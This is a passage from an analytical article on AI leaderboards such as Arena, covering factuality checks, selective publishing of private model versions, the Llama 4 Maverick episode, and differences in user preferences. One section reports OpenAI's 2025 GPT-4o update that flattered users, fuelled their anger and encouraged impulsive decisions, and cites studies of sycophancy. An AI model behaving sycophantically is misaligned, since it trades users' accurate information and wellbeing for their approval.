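Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way, from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. It judged 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims true. Text answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have about a 50% chance of containing a false one. The real chance is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, but false claims are common enough to matter in everyday use.

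The combined ranking weights votes at 75% and factual results at 25%. If model A wins 56% of votes against B but averages 40% in the factual contests, and these are the only two models, its combined share is 0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 40% = 52%. A's lead shrinks from 42 rating points to 14. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the 25% weight is high enough to keep inaccurate models from the top. A much higher weight would favour models that say very little, because a model can most easily avoid false claims by making no claims.

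When Arena launched the ranking, it did not report how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers, which would be the most direct measure of the problem. It found a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and described the two as largely independent. This suggests that votes do little to identify accurate models, but a correlation across models doesn't show how often individual voters chose the less accurate answer.

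Arena reported that OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level in the ranking as the factual weight increased, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply, and many open models fell to a lesser degree. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's newest ones were generally more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025. These results cover models available in July, and several of the current leaders came out later.

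The checkers can also be wrong. Correcting their estimates against verified claims makes the probabilities right on average, but they could still be less accurate for some companies' models than for others. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. That result concerns preferences, so it doesn't show that fact-checking agents favour their own company's models. Publishing the checkers' error rates for each company's models would help show whether they do. Arena does let readers inspect a sample of the claims.

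Even if Arena's checker made no mistakes, its averages would still give every claim equal weight. Arena calls the system "very pedantic". An answer with nineteen trivial truths and one dangerous falsehood scores 95%, while an answer with four useful truths and one harmless slip scores 80%. The system also checks only claims that can be confirmed online. No website lists the floor areas in the treasurer's building, so the mistakes in her letter would not have counted.

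### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests with users, then withdrew it within days. The update was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and flattered them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

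OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses with a mix of reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

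Before release, OpenAI's prepared evaluations of the update generally looked good. The company also compared the update with the existing model in a test with a small number of users. Such tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody had specifically flagged flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease.

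The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small changes. In this case the testers' informal impressions, a professional form of vibe-testing, revealed a problem that larger and more systematic tests missed. One case can't show how often that happens, and OpenAI has not said how many of the releases its testers disliked turned out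 to be fine.

### How much agreement people want

People can rate a flattering model highly even when it leaves them worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in *Science*. In the live chats, people discussed a real conflict with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. The agreeable model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. After eight exchanges, its users felt about 25% more in the right than the other group and were about 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show whether people went on to apologise less.

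People who can compare several styles often still choose the agreeable one. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, against the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side vote that records only which response someone prefers would count a choice based on feeling understood the same as one based on useful advice.

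Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less cause for alarm. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, raising many more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average, and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The information in the advice apparently outweighed the flattery. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

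These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. People preferred a typical level of agreement to a lower one in Cheng and colleagues' study, and to a higher one in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both directions with four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be agreeable, to different degrees. About 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and about 200 others each used one for feedback on emails they had written.

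People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Extra flattery brought no significant gain over the ordinary version, although with about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a small one. Another AI model graded the final emails as about equally good whichever version people had used. On a separate benchmark in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was the most accurate of the four. It was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

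## How developers can choose and tune the models that get ranked

OpenAI seems to have accidentally made GPT-4o flatter people by using thumbs-up ratings. A developer can also set out to raise its place in a public ranking without making the model it releases more useful. It can test many private versions and publish only the best score, train on data from the ranking platform, or submit a version that is tuned to win votes and never released to users.

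### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer tests 25 equally good versions of a model, and chance gives each score a standard error of 5 points, which is consistent with the 10-point margin of error that Arena gave its leading model in November. Each version has a 5% chance of scoring more than 8 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 25 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. A developer that publishes only the highest score will therefore usually publish one that overstates the model's quality.

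The average overstatement is

standard error × *e*(*N*),

where *e*(*N*) is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.163 for five draws and 1.965 for 25. The last column below uses a standard error of 11 points, roughly what a model has after 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing.

| Versions tested | *e*(*N*) | Overstatement, standard error 5 | Overstatement, standard error 11 |
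|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.163 | 5.8 points | 12.8 points |
| 25 | 1.965 | 9.8 points | 21.6 points |

The overstatement grows slowly, since going from five versions to 25 adds only 4 points in the first case. But ten points can move a model several places on a list as crowded as Arena's.

The error shrinks as the winning version collects new votes after release, because those votes were not used to choose it. If the ranking pools 4,500 private votes with 4,500 new ones, an overstatement of 9.8 points falls to 4.9. Scoring the model only on new votes would remove the error immediately.

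This arithmetic assumes that the versions' errors are independent. On a fixed benchmark they usually aren't, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. On Arena, different voters judge each version on different prompts. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, fitted scores to 135,632 public Arena votes and found that the errors in the scores of models from the same company were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.02. Each hidden version therefore inflates the best score about as much as possible.

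A top score can be too high even if nobody hides anything, because the leader of any long list has probably been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, where two models tied for first place with 79.2%. They estimate this score is 0.9 percentage points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

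In practice, a developer's versions also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is still 5. The top scorer among 25 versions would then score about 22 points above the average version, and about 18 of those points would be real, meaning they would persist in further voting. But if voters reward length or cheerfulness, the developer may simply have picked the version with the longest or most cheerful answers.

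### Twenty-seven private versions

The best-known study of these practices, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, draws on 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its commercial rivals.

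To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and the period included the run-up to a major Meta release, Llama 4.

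The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, as Arena was then called, replied correctly that the margins of error overlap. Each score has a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is slightly larger than the margin of error on the difference, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

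The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing can raise a score. The study's text reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the original plot was unrelated to Arena's data, because the researchers had drawn scores from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. LMArena's own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is believable.

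For 20 versions to produce a gain of 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times the error expected after 3,000 votes. Most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions, so LMArena has the better argument about the role of luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, accepts that versions can differ and argues that helping developers find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. But a company with 27 tries still has an advantage over a company with one, and the ranking doesn't show how many tries a model's developer had.

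### Learning from the platform's data

Developers can learn from Arena's data what voters ask and which answers win. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. Developers could request only 20% of the data involving their models if those models were hosted elsewhere. Testing more versions also brings in more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

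*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Each comparison sends the same prompt to two models, so the same prompt can count toward two developers' shares. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup.

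LMArena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, and that the figure of about 9% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The study's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers and differ mainly over which models to call open. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

The researchers then tested whether training on Arena data helps. They trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

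LMArena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not Arena, and that the result does not measure human votes. That objection is fair, although the study reports that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's. Training on recent Arena prompts could also help a model with the next month's, because 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. It is less clear that the improvement would be useless outside Arena, because MMLU can't detect better explanations or letters, and the researchers did not test the three copies on ordinary users' requests from other sources.

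### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced, in a launch text quoted by Willison, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different model to the public, and users soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen.

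LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expects developers to, and should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

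Meta had labelled the second-place version of Maverick experimental, and its rank may have accurately measured how much voters liked it. But anyone who chose Maverick because of that rank got a different version, which voters placed thirty positions lower. More votes for the experimental version could not have corrected this mismatch.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denied that private testing was an unstated policy, because it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules limit the ranking to models that other people can use (LMSYS, 2024). However, LMArena also promised to revise them to explicitly allow developers to test several versions of a model, which suggests that the original rules had not made this clear. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. In early 2025 it had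 tested nine for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

LMArena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that this reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and release whichever scores highest.

The study made five main recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted only one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
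|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena gives the results privately to the developer, which may also withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several versions allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Favour the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Typically equal chances for public models, with adjustments for integrity and user experience |
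| List every retired model | Adopted |

The last change matters because the researchers had counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to voters, but Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired.

Arena now also labels some scores as preliminary. It first planned to label a score only when the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but says only that the label is removed after "enough" new votes. This is a sensible way to deal with scores that are high by luck, though it doesn't address versions that really are better at winning votes.

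The rules on early releases address the Maverick problem. If a developer wants a score before the full public release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. As recently as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* said that a developer could choose the system prompt for its public model, but the newer policy omits that sentence.

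LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it, but Arena's current policy promises only portions of the data. Outsiders also can't tell how many private versions each company now tests. The current policy requires only 20% of comparisons to be between public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

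### Manipulation by outsiders

People unconnected to a developer can try to move a ranking by recognising a model from its answers and always voting for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites studies that found such attacks feasible at low cost. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 150 extra wins would raise a model with 5,000 votes by 10 points, and a model with 20,000 votes would need about 600. An attacker would have to view many more comparisons than that, because the site chooses which models appear. Arena's defences include software that looks for malicious users, a check against bots, limits on votes from each internet address, and the filter for abnormal voting patterns.

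### Arena's customers

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses models' performance using feedback from Arena's visitors. The customers include AI developers, so Arena takes money from companies whose models it ranks. In June 2026 it reported revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than triple the rate in December (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). This revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not guaranteed to recur. In January Arena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*).

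Arena responds that it treats all models the same and that the community's votes decide the outcome. Blind voting does make it hard to favour a customer during the vote, and outsiders can inspect the ranking program. Arena's customers also compete with each other, and they would have little reason to pay for its data if they thought a rival could buy a higher rank. On private testing, The Decoder quotes the team's view that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing".

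Although the votes are blind, Arena still decides how many private versions a company may test, how often each model appears, when to retire it and how to adjust the scores. If developers pay for tests of unreleased models, strictly limiting those tests would reduce Arena's revenue. The companies with the most money can also buy the most information about what voters like. Neither Willison nor *The Leaderboard Illusion* accuses Arena of altering votes for anyone, and a conflict of interest is not evidence that it has done so.

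Arena could partly address this concern by publishing more information. Yang and Chen suggest that a ranking's operator ask each developer for the number of versions it tested and a record showing that it chose those versions before seeing any results. A stated number would be hard to verify, so they also suggest scoring the selected version again on independent data. With the number of versions and the margin of error, a reader could use the formula above to estimate how much of a new leader's advantage might be luck.

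## How much preferences differ between people

A model's score is an average over everyone who voted, so even a score unaffected by luck or selection may not reflect any one person's preferences. Suppose half of a site's visitors choose model A over model B in 90% of comparisons, and the other half choose B in 90%. Each model wins half the votes, so the ranking shows a tie, just as it would if nobody had a preference and everyone voted at random. But in the divided group, a person who picks a model at random has a 50% chance of getting the one whose answers they will usually like less.

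Researchers can tell the two populations apart only if the same people vote more than once. Two votes by one person would agree 82% of the time in the divided population (0.9² + 0.1²) and 50% of the time in the indifferent one. Most visitors to Arena vote only once or twice, so it is hard to measure how much model preferences really differ between people or between tasks (preference heterogeneity).

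*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F. In one population, 60% of people rank them from A down to F and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In another, people's rankings are much more mixed, but 60% still prefer the earlier-lettered model in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks them A to F in both populations. If each person tries the top three, everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite among them, but 40% of people in the divided population try only the three models they like least.

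### Differences by age, ethnicity and politics

Arena doesn't know who its voters are. For the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain whose age, ethnicity and politics they knew. All three researchers work at Prolific, the company that recruited the participants.

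Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to two anonymous models side by side. The median conversation had six turns, and the whole task took about 15 minutes. Participants then picked the better model, or called a tie, on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

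Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's rank in each group differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

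Some of this movement must be sampling error, since even randomly chosen groups would produce slightly different rankings. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model appeared 132 to 188 times per group. That gives a margin of error of 50 to 59 points by the rough rule for Arena scores. Errors of this size would move a model by nearly two places on average if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, and by a little over one place if the standard deviation is 150.

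The shifts for ethnicity and politics are therefore about what chance could produce. The shift for age is larger, even though the age groups are about the same size as the others, so at least part of it is probably real. Magistral's fall with age also appears in two separate national samples. Petrova and colleagues don't report how far ranks would move between random groups, which would have been the best check. Their statistical model pulls small groups' results towards the overall result, more strongly where groups seem to differ little. This would remove more noise from the ethnic and political rankings than from the age rankings, and so exaggerate the contrast between them.

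The share of ties varied much more between questions than between groups. Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie on trust and safety, but 10% on the overall winner. An ordinary chat about cooking or sport gives people little reason to think one model is safer than the other, so the models may still differ in safety despite the high share of ties.

People under 35 rated the two models tied on task performance in 32% of comparisons and tied overall in 9.7%. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they judged the models equally good at the task but chose an overall winner for some other reason. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 39% and 12.5%, so that share was at least 26%.

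### Rankings for individual users

Preferences might differ more between individuals than between groups. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 users who had each voted at least 25 times in an early set of Arena votes on 20 models. They ranked the models for each user with both Elo and Bradley–Terry, then used a rank correlation to compare each personal ranking with the overall one.

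The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for most users.

To support that conclusion, they needed to compare the correlations with those expected if everyone had the same taste, but they did not. The average user cast about 59 votes. Each vote involves two models, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times per user, which is too few to rank them reliably.

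A model's score has a standard error of about *e* = 347/√*n* points after *n* appearances, or 143 points here. If the true scores have a standard deviation of *s* and everyone shares them, the correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one should be about

*s* / √(*s*² + *e*²).

The published results don't include *s*, so the table uses three possible values. A few very active people, one with 380 queries, raise the average number of votes, so most users probably voted fewer than 59 times. The table therefore also includes a user with 30 votes.

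| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected correlation, 59 votes | Expected correlation, 30 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 100 points | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 150 points | 0.72 | 0.60 |

If the 20 models' ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, users with identical tastes would produce correlations of about 0.5, close to the 0.43 that Gârbacea and colleagues found. The expected correlation would be lower still if some models appeared less often than others, because a model that a user saw only once or twice could end up with almost any rating. If the models differed more widely in quality, the gap between the expected and observed correlations would be larger, so real differences in taste could be larger too.

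The test had little chance of detecting such differences. Suppose each user's true scores typically differ from the average by 50 points, about twice the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November. The expected correlation for 59 votes would then fall only from 0.57 to 0.55. The data are therefore compatible with both shared tastes and substantial disagreement.

The 0.43 and 0.04 figures come from the same votes, so users' tastes can't explain the gap between them. Elo moves scores in small steps, so a model that starts at 1000 and wins its only match ends at 1016, while one that wins six matches out of eight ends at roughly 1050. With Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting score for a model that never lost is infinitely high, so the model that won its only match goes to the top unless the software limits such scores. When each model has few votes, several can end up at the extremes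 this way.

Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo smooths personal preferences towards the overall ranking. But each user's Elo scores start equal and change only with that user's votes, so nothing pulls them towards the overall ranking. Extreme scores should make the Bradley–Terry rankings much noisier, but probably not enough to erase a correlation that is visible in the same wins and losses. A correlation as low as 0.04 may therefore also reflect a problem in the fitting.

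The researchers also tried to predict each user's scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average scores for everyone. If the result holds, it is better evidence of real differences than the correlations are, because random noise can't be predicted from someone's prompts. But the test used only 18 users, and the researchers chose the design of their prediction models based on how well it performed on those same users.

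A simple check would be to randomly shuffle the votes among users, keeping each user's number of votes the same, and recalculate the correlations. If the real users' correlations were clearly lower than the shuffled ones, the difference would measure how much users' tastes differ.

### What people disagree about

In the preliminary draft *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) looks for differences in what people value rather than ranking models for each person. He uses Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. In his statistical model, the appeal of an answer depends on features such as its length, tone and formatting, and on the benchmark scores of the language model that wrote it. The weight on each feature can vary by prompt and by person.

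For each feature, the method estimates the average weight and the standard deviation of the weights across people. It assumes the weights follow a bell curve, so these two numbers also imply what share of people would like an answer less if it had more of the feature.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation between people | Implied share who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0.34 | 0.08 | Almost nobody |
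| Longer answers | 0.69 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Tables | 0.21 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Bold text | 0.10 | 0.68 | 44% |
| Emojis | 0.09 | 1.18 | 47% |

People broadly agree that they want a capable model but disagree about how its answers should look. Many voters like answers with emojis and almost as many don't, so the average shows only a slight preference for them.

Preferences about capability vary more with the prompt than with the person. On every kind of prompt, voters preferred models that scored well on knowledge benchmarks. High scores on coding benchmarks helped a model on mathematics and programming prompts, but counted against it on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. Caoui suggests that developers may be improving coding ability at the expense of fluency.

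The data contain only about 1.5 votes per user, and the 2025 votes can't be linked across sessions. Caoui therefore infers most of the variation between people from voting patterns that could not arise if everyone had the same taste. This makes it hard to tell whether a voter likes tables in general or made a request that suits a table. Caoui's model takes the prompt into account but reduces each one to three numbers, so some of the variation it attributes to people may come from their tasks.

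A small study from the company Area 2 AI also found that raters agreed more about correctness than about overall preference. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give better answers when told about the user's current state, such as their level of focus. Two raters independently judged the same 120 pairs of answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.959 on whether an answer was correct, 0.884 on whether it suited the user's state, and 0.551 on which answer was better overall.

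The raters saw the same description of the user and the same scoring guidance, so differences in what users need don't explain their disagreement. Almost every answer was correct, which made it easy to agree on correctness. Many pairs were close, and so hard to judge, because both answers came from the same model with slightly different instructions. With only two raters, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from taste and how much from inconsistency.

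### Models tuned to one person

If people's tastes differ a lot, a model trained on one person's choices should please that person more than a model trained on everyone's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries. All of them had rated models' answers in a 2023 study, which collected about 46 ratings per person on average.

The researchers used four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The first was unmodified. The second had instructions that described the user by demographic details, with or without a summary of their preferences. The third was trained on everyone's ratings together. The fourth was trained on the same ratings but also learned a short code for each person, which it received whenever that person used it.

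Two years after the first study, participants talked to all four without knowing which was which. They did this in four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. If participants had picked at random, each option would have received about 25% of first choices.

| Option | Share of first choices after one reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% |
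| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Unmodified model | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the instructions | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement over the unmodified model came from training on other people's ratings. When participants chose one of the two trained models, they chose the personal one 53% of the time. After longer conversations, they did not rank either trained model first significantly more often than the other, although they rated the personal one 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Compared with the unmodified model, they would have paid an extra 43 cents a week for the personal model and an extra 33 cents for the one trained on everyone's ratings.

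Length explains some of these results. Both trained models wrote longer answers, and each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal version kept a clear advantage over the unmodified model, while the other trained version lost more of its lead. The model with a description of the user wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of why it did poorly.

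The small gain from personal training could mean that people want much the same thing. It could also mean that 46 ratings were too few, or the method too weak, to learn what each person wanted. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that the description of their ideal AI they had written in 2023 still applied.

People's inconsistency also limits what any personal model can achieve. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, but they ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8% of the time.

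### Rankings for groups and prompts

The simplest alternative to one overall ranking is a separate ranking for each language, task or type of user. Arena already publishes such rankings. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided Arena's votes by the language of the prompt and found that people writing in languages other than English liked Gemini 2.0 Flash considerably more than Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking, although Claude was stronger overall. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. Because these five are the most extreme of many pairs, chance probably exaggerates the disagreement.

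Dividing voters into smaller groups leaves fewer votes in each, which can make people look more divided than they are. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages and found much wider gaps between models within language groups than in the overall ranking. They interpret this as stronger agreement within each language. But some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models, so few that chance alone produces huge gaps. Random groups of voters had narrower gaps, which supports their interpretation only if those groups were just as small.

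Moondra and colleagues also report that most decisive votes cancel out, because each can be matched with a vote for the opposing model. They give the share as nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72% in the main text. A high share is weak evidence of divided tastes because it mainly shows that the models are closely matched. If every voter had the same 64% chance of choosing the better of two models, 72 of every 100 votes would cancel out.

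They propose using a small collection of rankings. Five rankings together accounted for 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A ranking accounts for a vote if it gave the winner a high enough probability. But with five rankings, only one has to match each vote, and it can be picked after the result is known. Two exactly opposite rankings would match nearly every vote if both predicted large gaps between models, but they wouldn't help someone who didn't know which one to follow.

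Partial pooling, the method behind HUMAINE's group rankings, avoids treating a small group's results as more certain than they are. It reports a figure between the group's own result and the overall one:

adjusted difference = observed difference × *t*² / (*t*² + *e*²).

Here *t* is how much groups typically differ and *e* is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose a model scores 60 points higher with older users than overall, with a standard error of 28 points, and groups typically differ by 20 points. The adjusted difference is 20 points. If the same 60-point difference came from ten times as many votes, the adjusted difference would be about 50 points.

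The same formula shows how much weight people should give their own votes. If individuals typically differ from the average by 50 points, a user who casts 59 votes across 20 models should give those votes a weight of only about 11% and the public ranking the other 89%. Thirty votes on just two models should get a weight of about 55%, because they all compare the same pair. It therefore makes sense to pick two candidates from a public ranking and personally test only those.

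A ranking can also depend on the prompt instead of the person. Haghtalab and colleagues describe Frick and colleagues' *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which adjusts the Bradley–Terry scores to each prompt, so a request for a sonnet and a request for a spreadsheet formula can produce different rankings. This method needs no information about the user, and it fits Caoui's finding that the value of a model's abilities depends more on the task than on the person. It won't capture a lasting personal dislike of emojis, but the user can tell the model not to use them. Such instructions may work better than the user descriptions in PRISM-X, from which the model had to infer what each person would like.

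### Choosing a set of models

People who can try several models may not need a ranking, only a short list that includes a model that is good for them. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for such lists. A list of *k* models passes unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In their divided population, the list A, B and C fails because 40% of people prefer F to all three, and the limit is 33%. Their method for building better lists needs several votes from each person, and more for longer lists, so Arena could not apply it to visitors who vote only once.

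A maximal lottery, an older idea from voting theory, needs only the results for each pair of models. It assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any single opponent. The following invented example has three groups of users.

| Group | Share of users | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | A, B, C |
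| 2 | 30% | B, C, A |
| 3 | 25% | C, A, B |

Model A beats model B with 70% of the votes, B beats model C with 75%, and C beats A with 55%, so no model beats both of the others. If voters compare each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks them A, B, C. C comes last even though most voters prefer it to A, which comes first.

In a cycle of three, the lottery picks each model with a probability proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. B beats C by 50 percentage points, C beats A by 10, and A beats B by 40, so the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. A model drawn this way wins against B 0.5 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 50% of the time, counting B against itself as even. The result against A or C is also 50%.

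This lottery serves group 2 badly. Group 2's members like B best but would get it only one time in ten, so by their preferences the lottery would beat B just 5% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which chooses the probabilities that make the worst result for any group as good as possible. Here it gives each model a one-third chance, which raises the lottery's win rate against B in group 2 to 17% but lowers its overall win rate against A from 50% to 45%.

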